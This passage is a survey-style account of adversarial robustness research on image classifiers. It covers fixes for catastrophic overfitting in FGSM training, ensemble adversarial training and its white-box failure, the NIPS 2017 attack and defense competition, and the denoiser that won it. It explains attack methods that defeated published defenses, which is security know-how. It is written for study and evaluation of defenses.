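Andriushchenko and Flammarion's remedy, GradAlign, adds a penalty for misaligned gradients to the training loss:

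$$\Omega(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y),\,\eta}\Big[1-\cos\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y),\; \nabla_x L(\theta,x+\eta,y)\big)\Big], \qquad \eta_i \sim \mathrm{Uniform}[-\varepsilon,\varepsilon]$$

GradAlign reached 28.9% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 16/255, where training with a random start ended at 0% and ten-step PGD training reached 33.2%. Lowering GradAlign's penalty requires differentiating through the gradients, which makes training about three times slower than plain FGSM.

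de Jorge, Bibi and colleagues (2022), in *Make Some Noise*, avoided that cost. Their method, N-FGSM, adds noise of up to twice the budget, takes a full FGSM step from there and does not clip the result back to the budget:

$$x^{adv} = x+\eta+\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x+\eta,y)\big), \qquad \eta_i \sim \mathrm{Uniform}[-2\varepsilon,2\varepsilon]$$

N-FGSM matched or beat GradAlign on CIFAR-10 with a third of the computation. Wong and colleagues had suggested that noise helps because training examples must cover the whole permitted range. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by training on PGD examples in which every pixel value moved by the full budget, and robust accuracy was as high as with ordinary PGD training (50.6% against 50.5%). They argued instead that a random start followed by clipping makes the average perturbation smaller, so the linear approximation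 holds better. Plain FGSM with a step of 7/255 and no randomness reached 45.4%, against 45.6% with the random start. But N-FGSM's perturbations are larger than those of either method, and it still avoids the collapse, so smaller perturbations cannot be the whole explanation.

Both groups also trained ImageNet networks. The table gives each network's accuracy under 50-step PGD with ten random starts, at the perturbation budget used to train it.

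| Group | Training | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Andriushchenko and Flammarion | FGSM | 42.1% | 30.6% | 20.6% |
| Andriushchenko and Flammarion | FGSM with random start | 41.1% | 27.8% | 0.1% |
| Andriushchenko and Flammarion | FGSM with GradAlign | 41.4% | 30.5% | 20.3% |
| de Jorge and colleagues | FGSM | 38.2% | 25.9% | 0.1% |
| de Jorge and colleagues | FGSM with random start | 36.9% | 25.1% | 16.5% |
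| de Jorge and colleagues | N-FGSM | 38.1% | 26.3% | 17.1% |

Even plain FGSM worked at 2/255 and 4/255, so single-step training on ImageNet did not need a random start at these budgets. At 6/255 the groups disagree about which method collapses. Andriushchenko and Flammarion were unable to repeat their runs with different random seeds, and chance may well have decided which method collapsed at a budget so close to the point where single-step training starts to fail.

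### Research on the cause in 2025 and 2026

Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, tracked the collapse more closely by saving the weights every 100 batches during FGSM training on CIFAR-10. In one interval, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. A running average of the weights stayed robust throughout. Pan then tested the network at points along a straight line from the averaged weights to the collapsed ones. The training loss stayed within 7.5% of its usual level, but the network lost 69% to 77% of its robust accuracy.

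According to the 2017 analysis, the training loss might not distinguish a robust network from one with masked gradients. Pan's measurements show that in a real network it does not, and that no barrier of high loss separates the two. Once the weights begin to drift toward masking, there is almost no gradient to pull them back.

Pan's remedy resets the weights to their running average whenever robust accuracy on held-out images drops. It prevented the collapse in every run, but only with a training loss that also penalizes differences between the network's outputs on clean and attacked images. With plain FGSM training, the running average eventually drifts too, and the reset fails. Pan also found that accuracy under three-step PGD rose to 86% after the collapse while ten-step PGD broke the network, so a weak iterative attack can be as misleading as FGSM.

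Other work looks at what the collapsed network has learned. Zhao and colleagues compare single-step perturbations to backdoor triggers. They trained a network on CIFAR-10 at 16/255 with a random start, and it ended with 76.6% accuracy under FGSM and 0% under PGD. Further training on clean images weakened its reliance on the triggers, but the collapse soon returned when adversarial training resumed. Penalizing weights far from their layer's average worked better. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) reports that a collapsing network almost completely loses the features that several classes share. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) links the collapse to gradients that concentrate in a few pixel values. These accounts are compatible with Pan's, which explains why training allows the change rather than what the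 network learns from it. It is less clear which changes come first and which are consequences.

### How far the 2017 verdict still holds

Single-step training can now nearly match the robustness of PGD training on small images. In *FastAT Benchmark*, Pan and Yao (2026) trained more than twenty methods with the same network and schedule and tested them with AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks that needs no tuning. On CIFAR-10, PGD training with averaged weights had 50.5% robust accuracy. Two single-step methods, NuAT and LIET, reached 50.1% and 50.0% in about 40% of the training time. NuAT penalizes differences between outputs on clean and perturbed images, and LIET removes information about the label from the perturbations. N-FGSM had 47.8%, and the random start of 2020 had 43.1%, with a standard deviation of more than 5 points. Some methods are still unreliable. On CIFAR-100, which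 has 100 classes of similar images, NuAT fell to 14.4%, while PGD training had 26.9%.

These results show that a network can become robust by training on its own single-step examples, contrary to the common conclusion. The degenerate minimum exists, but training can avoid it. The diagnosis of the 2016 network is still correct, because it is based on attacks that fooled that network.

The later remedies also might not have fixed the 2016 recipe, which used budgets of up to 16/255. The successful single-step runs on ImageNet described here used budgets of at most 6/255, and at that budget the best network had about 20% robust accuracy. On CIFAR-10, de Jorge and colleagues found that the gap between single-step and ten-step training grows with the budget.

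At 4/255, the network from Wong's group was about four times as accurate under untargeted PGD as the 2016 network was under the iterative least-likely method, even though untargeted PGD is the harder test.

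## Ensemble adversarial training

Single-step training failed in 2016 because the network's own weights shaped the examples it trained on. Tramèr and colleagues reduced that influence with ensemble adversarial training, which takes most of the adversarial examples from other networks with fixed weights. The method made ImageNet classifiers much more robust to the transfer attacks of 2017, but not to white-box attacks.

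### Training on examples from other networks

The method starts with two or three networks that already have ordinary training. For each batch, the training program picks one source at random, either one of these fixed networks or the network being trained. It computes Step-LL examples on that source for half the images, leaves the other half clean, and updates only the network being trained. Leaving out the clean half, the objective is

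$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\;\mathbb{E}_{j}\Big[L\big(\theta,\; x^{adv}_{\varphi_j},\; y\big)\Big]$$

Here j is the source drawn for the batch, and φ_j is that source's weights. One source is the network being trained, so its φ_j is θ. The other sources are fixed networks, whose weights never change. If there are two fixed networks, the network being trained can weaken only a third of its adversarial examples by masking its gradients. It can lower its loss on the other two-thirds only by classifying them correctly.

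Tramèr and colleagues trained three ImageNet networks this way. The number in the short name of each Inception v3 version is the number of sources, including the network itself.

| Trained network | Short name | Fixed source networks |
|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | ens3 | Inception v3, ResNet v2 with 50 layers |
| Inception v3 | ens4 | Inception v3, ResNet v2 with 50 layers, Inception-ResNet v2 |
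| Inception-ResNet v2 | ens | Inception v3, Inception-ResNet v2 |

They later released the weights, and many attackers and defenders built on them. Hugging Face's *Ensemble Adversarial Inception ResNet v2* gives instructions for loading the third network with timm, a library of image models.

The method can require less computation per batch than ordinary single-step training. Because the other networks are fixed, their gradients can be computed once for the whole training set, and then only the batches that use the trained network's own gradient need extra work. Tramèr and colleagues instead kept all the networks in memory, so they had to halve the batch on each of their 50 machines to 16 images. The Inception v3 networks needed about 280 passes through the training data, compared with 187 for the 2016 network, partly because the batches were smaller and partly because the examples were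 harder.

### A theorem about future attackers

Training on examples from two or three networks is of little use unless the resulting robustness extends to examples from other networks. Tramèr and colleagues compared this problem to domain adaptation, in which a model trained on data from some sources is used on data from another. Here each attack is a source. Their informal theorem is that a network that resists its training attacks also has bounded error on a future transfer attack, as long as that attack is not "much stronger", on average, than the ones used in training.

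The formal version assumes for simplicity that all N training examples come from attacks on k fixed networks, written 𝒜₁ to 𝒜ₖ. With probability at least 1 − p, for a future attack 𝒜*,

$$\sup_{h\in\mathcal{H}}\big|\hat{R}(h,\mathcal{A}_{train})-R(h,\mathcal{A}^{*})\big| \;\le\; \mathrm{disc}_{\mathcal{H}}(\mathcal{A}_{train},\mathcal{A}^{*})+2R_N(\mathcal{H})+O\!\left(\sqrt{\tfrac{\ln(1/p)}{N}}\right)$$

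The left side is the largest gap, for any network h in the class ℋ, between its average loss on the training examples and its expected loss under the future attack. The last two terms on the right cover ordinary overfitting and shrink toward zero as N grows. The first term, the discrepancy, measures how much the future attack differs from the training attacks:

$$\mathrm{disc}_{\mathcal{H}}(\mathcal{A}_{train},\mathcal{A}^{*})=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\;\sup_{h_1,h_2\in\mathcal{H}}\Big|\Pr_{\mathcal{A}_i}[h_1=h_2]-\Pr_{\mathcal{A}^{*}}[h_1=h_2]\Big|$$

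Each probability is the share of an attack's images on which two networks give the same answer. Suppose two networks agree on 90% of the images from a single training attack but on only 40% of those from the future attack. The discrepancy is then at least 0.5, and if the loss counts errors, the theorem allows the error rate to be 50 percentage points higher under the future attack than in training. Roughly speaking, the discrepancy is small when the order of networks by robustness is the same under the future attack as under the training attacks.

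Nobody can calculate this quantity for an attack that does not exist yet. The quantity is also a worst case over every pair of networks in the class, and large networks are so flexible that some pair will probably agree on one attack's images and disagree on another's. The bound may therefore be too loose to rule anything out. A white-box attack is an extreme case because it harms the network it was computed on far more than any other, which changes the ranking. The theorem gives a reason to hope that robustness will carry over to similar attacks, but it does not provide a figure for ImageNet. Tramèr and colleagues thought stronger guarantees were infeasible at that scale and relied on experiments.

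### Results against held-out networks

"Ensemble Adversarial Training: Attacks and Defenses" tests its models with attacks computed on three networks that played no part in training: Inception v4, a 50-layer ResNet v1 and a 101-layer ResNet v2. It also attacks all three together as a fourth source. It runs five attacks on each source, Step-LL, R+Step-LL (which takes a random step first), FGSM, iterative FGSM and PGD, for a total of 20 transfer attacks. The tests use 10,000 random test images and a budget of 16/256, almost the same as 16/255.

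The table gives top-1 error rates. The last column gives each network's highest error rate under any one of the 20 attacks.

| Network | Training | Clean | White-box Step-LL | Worst transfer attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | Ordinary | 22.0% | 69.6% | 51.2% |
| Inception v3 | Single-step | 22.0% | 26.6% | 40.8% |
| Inception v3 | Ensemble (ens3) | 23.6% | 30.0% | 34.0% |
| Inception v3 | Ensemble (ens4) | 24.2% | 43.3% | 33.4% |
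| Inception-ResNet v2 | Ordinary | 19.6% | 50.7% | 44.4% |
| Inception-ResNet v2 | Single-step | 19.8% | 21.4% | 34.5% |
| Inception-ResNet v2 | Ensemble | 20.2% | 26.0% | 27.0% |

The worst transfer attack raised Inception-ResNet v2's error to 44.4% without a defense, 34.5% with single-step training and 27.0% with ensemble training. These rates are about 25, 15 and 7 points above each network's own clean error. Ensemble training raised the clean error by 0.6 points over ordinary training, a small increase compared with the improvement under attack. Inception v3's clean error rose more, by 1.6 points with two fixed source networks and 2.2 with three.

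With the third source network, the worst transfer error fell by only 0.6 points, which could easily be chance with 10,000 images, while the error under white-box Step-LL rose from 30.0% to 43.3%. The share of adversarial examples computed on the trained network itself had dropped from a third to a quarter, so it was trained less against its own gradients. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that the main benefit comes from separating the attack from the network being trained, and that variety among the sources matters less.

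That conclusion rests on one pair of ImageNet networks, and their MNIST results were mixed. On MNIST, they trained four small architectures with one fixed source and with three, and measured the error under the worst of 12 transfer attacks. Using three sources instead of one lowered the error from 38.6% to 29.8% for one architecture and from 17.2% to 14.5% for another. It made almost no difference for the third and raised the error from 6.8% to 8.8% for the fourth.

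### How demanding the transfer test was

Taking the worst of 20 attacks is stricter than averaging them, but the 20 were not very strong. The most damaging were the FGSM attacks, which take a single step like the Step-LL attacks used in training, and the others transferred less well. Attacking the three held-out networks together did not produce stronger attacks. The test therefore showed that the networks resisted attacks similar to those in training, the kind the theorem gives most reason to expect them to resist.

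All the held-out networks also had ordinary training. Kannan and colleagues instead computed transfer attacks on a network they had trained on multi-step adversarial examples. Their most effective attack, an iterative one aimed at random classes, cut the accuracy of an ensemble-trained Inception v3 to 47.1%, from the 66.6% that Tramèr's group had reported. They suspected that the source network's training made the attack so effective. The attacker still had no access to the target's weights, so ensemble training was supposed to stop this kind of attacker. The attack was also an example of the "much stronger" attack that the theorem excludes.

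Tramèr and colleagues ran a few tests with defended networks as sources. They reported that ens3 was not vulnerable to images computed on ens4, but those images came from the same set of attack methods. They also cited work by Xiao and others in which ensemble-trained networks withstood adversarial examples from a generative network, on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

### Better gradients without white-box robustness

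Ensemble training reduced gradient masking. In the 2016 network, Step-LL had reached only 7% of the highest loss an iterative attack could find. With ensemble training it reached 13% in ens3 and 18% in ens4, about as much as in an ordinary network. A two-step iterative attack, which follows the gradient at both steps, once again did more damage than R+Step-LL, which starts with a random step.

They also estimated how many directions an attacker could use to perturb each image, by searching for up to 100 mutually perpendicular perturbations that each fooled the network. They tested 500 correctly classified images. In an ordinary Inception v3, 30% of the images had more than 50 such perturbations. In the 2016 network, at perturbation limits of 10 and above, about 80% of the images had none, while most of the rest had at least 90. In ens3, only a small fraction of images had many. But the search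 follows the gradient, so it may have found none for most images in the 2016 network only because that network's gradients were masked.

Ensemble adversarial training did not make networks robust to an attacker who has their weights. Tramèr and colleagues reported that ensemble-trained networks fail under white-box R+Step-LL and iterative attacks, with error rates similar to those of the 2016 network. Kannan and colleagues later measured 1.3% accuracy for ensemble training under the most damaging of several targeted white-box attacks, compared with 0.7% for ordinary training.

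The training examples help explain the failure. Adversarial training should use the input change that most raises the loss of the network being trained. An example computed on a different network approximates that change only as well as it transfers, and Step-LL examples transfer only moderately. The network therefore learns to resist moderate attacks that it cannot weaken, but it is rarely or never trained on the worst ones.

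Tramèr and colleagues claimed robustness only against attackers without access to the model. Such an attacker knows the training method and the architectures of both the model and the fixed source networks, and can collect similar data, but does not know the trained weights and cannot query the model. Tramèr and colleagues considered robustness against these attackers a reasonable and more achievable goal for deployed systems, which may keep their weights secret. Many deployed systems do answer queries, however, and they acknowledged that if the answers include confidence scores, an attacker could use them to estimate the gradient and then run R+FGSM. They left tests of such attacks to later work.

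The limited claim also explains why ensemble adversarial training is not among the defenses that Athalye and colleagues tested in 2018. They studied papers accepted at ICLR, a machine learning conference, that claimed white-box robustness without a proof. They excluded this paper because it claimed security only against attackers without access to the model. The paper had already reported that white-box attacks work, so another successful one would not have contradicted it. The defense's absence from the list of broken defenses is therefore not evidence that it is robust.

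### From first place to 56th

The NIPS 2017 competition tested the ensemble-trained Inception-ResNet against attacks its designers had not chosen. The organizers entered it as a baseline defense and ran every submitted attack against every defense. They scored each defense by its average accuracy over all attacks. The table combines figures from Tramèr's group and from the competition report by Kurakin and colleagues.

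| | First development round | Final round |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline | August 1, 2017 | October 1, 2017 |
| Images | 1,000, available to the teams | 5,000, secret |
| Weights of the baseline | Not public | Public |
| Average accuracy | 95.3% | 77.3% |
| Place | 1st of 70 | 56th of 107 |
| Accuracy under the worst attack | Not reported | 1.9% |

In the first round, the network beat the second-placed defense, which scored 89.9%, by more than five points. The images were easy, and the network classified 97.9% of them correctly without any attack, so the attacks lowered its accuracy by only 2.6 points on average. Tramèr and colleagues then released the weights in a file dated August 18. In the final, the network classified 93 of 5,000 images correctly under the most damaging attack.

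The two scores come from different images and different attacks, so the 18-point drop does not measure the effect of releasing the weights. The change of images probably matters little, because the organizers made both sets the same way, by collecting new photographs, labeling them with an existing classifier and checking the labels by hand. The attacks changed much more. Teams had two more months to improve their attacks, and would have found better ones even without the weights.

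There is good evidence that the weights made a large difference, however. Several leading teams computed their attacks on the released networks, and the winner of the untargeted track used all three. Yerkebulan Berdibekov, who finished fourth in the defense track, measured how often different attacks fooled the ensemble-trained Inception-ResNet at a budget of 16:

| Networks used to compute the attack | Error |
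|---|---|
| One undefended Inception v3 | 10.6% |
| Seven undefended networks | 23.8% |
| Four adversarially trained networks, including the target | 94.4% |
| Nine networks of both kinds, including the target | 95.0% |

Judging by the percentages, he seems to have used only about 160 images, but the gap between 24% and 94% is far too large to be chance. Once the target was one of the source networks, the attack was effectively white-box, and Tramèr and colleagues had already reported that their networks fail under such attacks. The average score stayed at 77.3% because it included many weaker attacks.

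Some attacks succeeded without the target's weights. Sangxia Huang, who came second in both attack tracks, computed attacks on seven networks, including the ensemble-trained Inception-ResNet and the 2016 network, and tested them on ens3 and ens4, which he had held out. At 16/255 they fooled ens3 on 62.8% of the images and ens4 on 58.1%, well above the 34% error that Tramèr's group had found under their strongest transfer attack. An undefended Inception v4, also held out, misclassified 91.7%, so ensemble training still gave some protection.

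In April 2020 Tramèr and colleagues revised their paper, changing the abstract's claim that ensemble training gave "strong robustness" against attackers without model access to "stronger robustness". They added that the best transfer attack known by then cut the accuracy of their most robust network to 22% with perturbations of 16/255, and that multi-step adversarial training had superseded their results.

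## The NIPS 2017 competition on attacks and defenses

Google Brain organized a competition for the 2017 meeting of NIPS, a machine learning conference now called NeurIPS, to test ImageNet defenses against attacks that other people had built. The ensemble-trained network fell from first place to 56th in this contest. Kaggle, a website for data science contests, hosted the leaderboard and collected the entries.

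The organizers wanted a better test than researchers could run on their own work. A researcher who proposes a defense usually chooses the attacks as well, so a good result may only mean that nobody tried the right one. Similarly, a new attack may succeed only because the researcher implemented the defense badly. Kurakin and colleagues considered a contest, in which both sides want to win, less conclusive than a mathematical proof but much closer to a real security problem than a defender's own tests.

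### Rules

The contest had three tracks. In the untargeted track, a program received images and returned altered copies that an unknown classifier was supposed to misclassify. In the targeted track, the program also received a target class for each image. In the defense track, a program received images and returned labels.

Teams submitted code, and the organizers ran every attack on the images, then ran every defense on all the altered images. Each program ran in an isolated container, so an attack could not query a defense. Attackers had to prepare images that would fool as many classifiers as possible, although they could use any publicly available network weights.

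The competition used 1,000 images for development and 5,000 secret images for the final. The organizers split the images into batches of 100 and drew a perturbation budget for each batch from 4/255, 8/255, 12/255 and 16/255. Only about a quarter of the images therefore had the 16/255 budget that most of the research papers used. The organizers told each attack program its budget and clipped any pixel change that exceeded it.

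A program had 500 seconds per batch, or five seconds per image. *CAAD 2018* (2018) lists the hardware as a machine with 24 GB of memory and one Tesla K80 graphics card. The time limit restricted the attackers most. Four of the five leading untargeted attacks took between 421 and 497 seconds per batch. In *Kaggle NIPS Competitions 2017*, the participant toshi-k describes stopping an attack after 15 steps to finish in time, and says that more steps or source networks would easily have made it stronger.

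The competition held three optional development rounds, in August, on September 1, and on September 15. Only the final round, in October, counted.

### Average and worst-case scores

A defense earned one point for every altered image it classified correctly. Its score was the share of possible points it earned:

$$\text{Score}(d)=\frac{1}{|A|\,N}\sum_{a\in A}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\big[\,d(a(I_k))=y_k\,\big]$$

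Here A is the set of attacks, targeted and untargeted, N is the number of images, I_k is an image and y_k is its true label. The bracket equals 1 if defense d gives the true label to the image altered by attack a, and 0 otherwise. An untargeted attack earned a point each time a defense gave a wrong label, while a targeted attack earned one only when the defense gave the target class. When scoring defenses, the organizers ignored attacks that failed on any image, and when scoring attacks, they ignored failed defenses.

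After the contest, they also computed a worst-case score, which is the defense's accuracy against the single attack that hurt it most:

$$\text{Worst}(d)=\min_{a\in A}\;\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\big[\,d(a(I_k))=y_k\,\big]$$

The two scores can rank defenses in opposite orders, for example, when one defense has 98%, 98% and 12% accuracy against three attacks and another has 60% against each.

| Defense | Attack 1 | Attack 2 | Attack 3 | Average | Worst case |
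|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 98% | 98% | 12% | 69% | 12% |
| Second | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |

The first defense does best on average, but an attacker using the third attack fools it on 88% of the images, compared with only 40% for the second defense.

With more attacks, a single failure lowers the average even less. The published point totals imply that 145 attacks counted toward the defense scores. If the first defense had 98% accuracy against 144 of them and 12% against the other, its average would be 97.4%. Its average would fall below the second defense's 60% only if about 44% of the attacks cut its accuracy to 12%.

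### The defenses in the final

The final had 107 defenses, 91 untargeted attacks and 65 targeted attacks. The table lists the five leading defenses, the defense with the highest worst-case score, and the organizers' best baseline, which was the ensemble-trained Inception-ResNet.

| Place | Team | Average | Worst case | Median time per 100 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | TSAIL | 95.3% | 11.8% | 51 s |
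| 2 | iyswim | 92.4% | 25.2% | 126 s |
| 3 | Anil Thomas | 91.5% | 26.7% | 97 s |
| 4 | erko | 91.2% | 29.2% | 87 s |
| 5 | Stanford & Suns | 91.1% | 6.8% | 129 s |
| 24 | Rafael Moraes | 87.2% | 53.6% | 17 s |
| 56 | Baseline | 77.3% | 1.9% | 17 s |

TSAIL, a team from Tsinghua University, won by almost three points, but one attack fooled its defense on 88% of the images and caused about 13% of all its errors. The defense's average accuracy was still high because few attacks worked against it. Based on the point totals, at most 12 of the 145 attacks can have pushed its accuracy below 50%.

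Moraes's defense finished 24th, with an average score eight points below the winner's, but its worst-case score was 42 points higher. The organizers ranked teams only by average score, so teams had no reason to aim for a high worst-case score.

The average is the accuracy to expect against a randomly chosen attack from the competition, but an attacker would not choose at random. Ian Goodfellow, one of the organizers, later made this objection to evaluations in general. He argued in *New CleverHans Feature* (2018) that a defense is weak if it does badly against even one permitted attack, because attackers will use the most effective method they have. A long list of failed attacks can hide such a weakness.

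Goodfellow considered even the worst-case score too generous, because an attacker may be able to choose a different attack for each image. If one attack fools a classifier only on the first of two images and another only on the second, the worst-case score is 50%, but the attacker can fool the classifier on both. The all-or-nothing score would be zero, because it counts an image only if the defense classifies it correctly under every attack. The organizers did not report all-or-nothing scores, so we know only that the score for Moraes's defense was at most 53.6%. According to Carlini and colleagues, the worst-case and all-or-nothing scores are often close in practice.

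The average score is partly justified because the contest allowed no queries, so attackers could not see which attack worked best on each image. An attacker who knows nothing about the target might pick an attack that works poorly against it. But many real attackers can try again after a failure, and for them the worst-case score is more realistic.

### The attacks in the final

The untargeted attacks were scored by the share of images they made the defenses misclassify.

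| Place | Team | Average error caused | Error on the most resistant defense |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | TSAIL | 78.2% | 13.6% |
| 2 | Sangxia Huang | 77.7% | 34.1% |
| 3 | Stanford & Sun | 77.4% | 27.2% |
| 4 | iwiwi | 76.9% | 13.5% |
| 5 | toshi_k | 75.6% | 33.2% |
| 44 | Baseline (FGSM) | 34.6% | 1.7% |

The best attack caused 78% error on average across all defenses, while the best defense averaged 95% accuracy against all attacks. Both averages could be high because many of the opponents were weak. Against at least one defense, the winning attack caused only 13.6% error.

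The winner again depended on the scoring rule. TSAIL had the highest average score, and Huang had the highest worst-case score. *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (2017) reports that TSAIL computed its attack on eight networks. One of the participants produced a third ranking, based on Google's PageRank method for ranking web pages, which put iwiwi first. Preferred Networks, the company behind iwiwi, took this as a sign that its attack was especially effective against the leading defenses. Most teams used gradients to alter each image, whereas iwiwi trained a network to produce the altered images directly.

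The worst-case scores also show the advantage of choosing second. If the defender chooses first and the attacker picks the most damaging entry, the best defense is Moraes's, with 53.6% accuracy. If an untargeted attacker chooses first, the best attack is Huang's, but one of the defenses still keeps 65.9% accuracy. A company that deploys a classifier usually has to choose first, because attackers can study the classifier for as long as it is in use.

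### Why targeted attacks scored lower

The winning targeted attack, also from TSAIL, produced the target class on 40.2% of the images, about half the score of the team's untargeted attack. Fifth place scored 34.8%, and the best baseline 20.0%. Every targeted attack scored 0% against at least one defense.

A targeted attack must make a network predict one chosen class, and this effect rarely transfers to other networks. The team FatFingers, which finished third, computed ten-step targeted attacks on single networks for 1,000 images. The attacks usually produced the target class on the network used to compute them. They also lowered accuracy on other networks, but those networks made different mistakes and almost never predicted the target class.

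Methods that help untargeted attacks transfer also tended to interfere with targeted ones. Huang's untargeted attack averaged gradients over slightly distorted copies of each image, so that the perturbation would not depend on the exact position of every pixel. When he aimed for a target class, the same distortions sharply reduced success, even on networks whose weights he had. toshi-k smoothed the gradient across neighboring pixels. The untargeted attack was easy enough to succeed despite this restriction, but the targeted attack sometimes became weaker, so toshi-k applied much less smoothing there.

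TSAIL did not see its targeted attacks transfer between networks, so it computed them on widely used public ones. Much of its 40.2% score probably came from defenses that contained those networks.

The 65 targeted attacks also affected the defense scores. A defense lost a point for any wrong label, so a targeted attack could lower its score without producing the target label, but the teams that built these attacks had no reason to aim for any other wrong label.

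### Simple defenses and a shared network

According to Tramèr and colleagues, Moraes's entry randomly perturbed each image before passing it to the released ensemble-trained Inception-ResNet. That network alone was the baseline. The perturbation raised the average score from 77.3% to 87.2% and the worst-case score from 1.9% to 53.6%, without changing the median running time.

This is probably because attacks computed from the baseline's public weights relied on a precise change to each image, which an additional random change often spoiled. But the attackers did not know that this defense would add a random change. Goodfellow notes that an attacker can counter a random defense by choosing the altered image that works best on average over several runs. The 53.6% therefore does not measure accuracy against an attacker who knows the defense.

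Berdibekov's fourth-placed entry, erko, used a median filter, a common tool for removing noise from photographs. The entry replaced each pixel value with the median of a two-by-two window, then averaged the predictions of several adversarially trained networks. The filter works best against perturbations that alternate between neighboring pixels. If an attacker changes the four pixels in a window from 120 to 136, 104, 136 and 104, the median is halfway between the two middle values, so it is still 120. If the attacker raises all four to 136, the median is 136 and the filter removes nothing.

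Berdibekov compared error rates with and without the filter, at a budget of 16/255. The attacks did not take the filter into account.

| Networks used to compute the attack | Four adversarially trained networks | Same, with filter | Ordinary Inception v3 | Same, with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Inception v3 | 12.5% | 14.4% | 100% | 100% |
| Seven ordinary networks | 28.8% | 35.0% | 100% | 97.5% |
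| The four adversarially trained networks | 100% | 39.4% | 26.3% | 27.5% |
| Nine networks of both kinds | 99.4% | 43.1% | 99.4% | 95.6% |

The filter greatly reduced the damage from attacks computed on the four adversarially trained networks themselves. It made the same defense slightly worse against attacks computed on ordinary networks, and it did almost nothing for an ordinary Inception v3, even against attacks computed on that network. Berdibekov suspected that the filter was not really cleaning the images. More likely, attacks on adversarially trained networks depended on exact pixel values, so almost any small change to the image would have weakened them.

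Before the contest ended, the leading attack teams were fooling filtered defenses on as many as 50% to 60% of the images by making their perturbations smoother, Berdibekov reported. In the final, the most effective attack against his own defense caused it to misclassify 71% of the images.

Most of the top entries built on the released ensemble-trained network and changed the image before classifying it. The team iyswim randomly resized and padded each image. *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser* (Liao, Liang and colleagues, 2017) describes the winning entry, which used a trained denoiser in front of four classifiers, two of them ensemble-trained. In 23rd place, toshi-k averaged the released network's predictions over flipped and slightly shifted copies of each image. Many teams also averaged outputs across several networks or several versions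 of an image.

Tramèr and colleagues observed that defenses using ensemble adversarial training did better in the worst case. The training alone cannot explain this, because the baseline also used it and scored only 1.9%. The better entries differed from the baseline by including a step that the attackers had not seen.

### How much the contest proved

The results support the organizers' argument that independent attackers find weaknesses that designers miss, as Huang did with the ensemble-trained networks. The best entries in every track also improved on the baselines from round to round. However, the attackers and defenders were not entirely separate teams, since TSAIL won all three tracks and several other teams entered more than one.

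High scores were easier to reach on these images because labeling them with an existing classifier favored photographs that classifiers already recognize. The baseline classified about 98% of the clean development images correctly, compared with about 80% of the ImageNet validation images. The winner's 95.3% therefore cannot be compared with ImageNet validation accuracies.

Many of the attacks were also weak. The FGSM baseline finished 44th of 91 in the untargeted track, and the best targeted baseline finished 24th of 65. More than half of all the attacks scored below the organizers' sample code, yet each counted as much toward a defense's average as the winning attack.

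The contest's most serious limit was that attackers had no access to the final defenses. In *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) describe it as a contest in which the attacker does not even know which defense is in use. With access to the models and a budget of only 2/255, they cut accuracy to 0% for the winner's denoising method and to below 1% for random resizing. Alexey Kurakin, who led the organizers' report, also helped plan a 2018 contest in which attackers could query the defenses. The proposal, *Adversarial Vision Challenge* by Brendel, Rauber and colleagues (2018), calls defending against the 2017 kind of attack "much simpler" than resisting attacks made for a particular model.

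Kurakin and colleagues concluded only that practical systems might reach a reasonable level of robustness when attackers have no access to them. Even this conclusion depended on the attacks available in October 2017. In March 2018, *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity* introduced a stronger transfer attack and tested it on the contest's top three defenses and three baseline networks. The new attack's average success rate was 73.0%, compared with 66.4% for the contest's winning attack.

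## The winning image denoiser and its failure under white-box attack

Liao and colleagues won the NIPS 2017 defense competition with a neural network that cleaned each image before classification. They called it a high-level representation guided denoiser. It worked well against attackers who did not know about it, both in the contest and in their own tests. In 2018 two groups computed attacks through the denoiser and the classifier together, and accuracy fell to 0%.

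### Predicting the noise

Adversarial training makes one network learn to classify photographs and resist perturbations at the same time. Liao and colleagues thought that removing the perturbation would be easier to learn as a separate task. They left the classifier unchanged and trained a second network, D, to predict the attacker's change, which they then subtracted from the image:

$$\hat{x} = x^{adv} - D(x^{adv})$$

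A perfect denoiser would output exactly the attacker's perturbation, or zero for a clean image.

The denoiser is a U-Net, a design originally developed for medical images. It shrinks the image in stages to capture large shapes, then enlarges it to full size. An autoencoder does the same, but all its information must pass through the small middle layers, which lose fine detail. A U-Net also has direct connections between layers of equal resolution in its two halves, so detail can bypass the middle. Cleaning with an autoencoder reduced Inception v3's accuracy on unattacked images from 76.7% to 58.3%, while a U-Net trained the same way reduced it only to 75.3%.

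### Small leftover errors and the loss

Liao and colleagues first trained the U-Net to make the cleaned image match the original pixel by pixel:

$$L_{pixel} = \|x-\hat{x}\|_1$$

On adversarial images computed against the classifier with a perturbation size of 16/255, this denoiser cut the average pixel error by 62%, but the classifier's accuracy fell from 14.4% to 13.8%. The autoencoder left more than twice as much pixel error, yet it raised accuracy to 36.7%.

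To find the cause, they measured how much each layer's output on 30 adversarial images differed from its output on the original photographs. The error left by the U-Net grew from layer to layer, which they called error amplification. At the top of the network, it was close to the error without a denoiser and much larger than the error from random noise.

Pixel error can mislead because some pixels affect the classifier's score more than others. In an invented example with two pixel values, the score for the true class changes by 0.5 for each unit of error in the first value and by 0.01 for each unit in the second. An error of 2 in the first value changes the score by 1.0, while an error of 16 in the second changes it by 0.16. The denoiser that makes the first error has the lower pixel loss, even though its error does about six times as much harm to the score.

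The remedy was to compare what the classifier computes from the two images:

$$L = \|f_l(\hat{x})-f_l(x)\|_1$$

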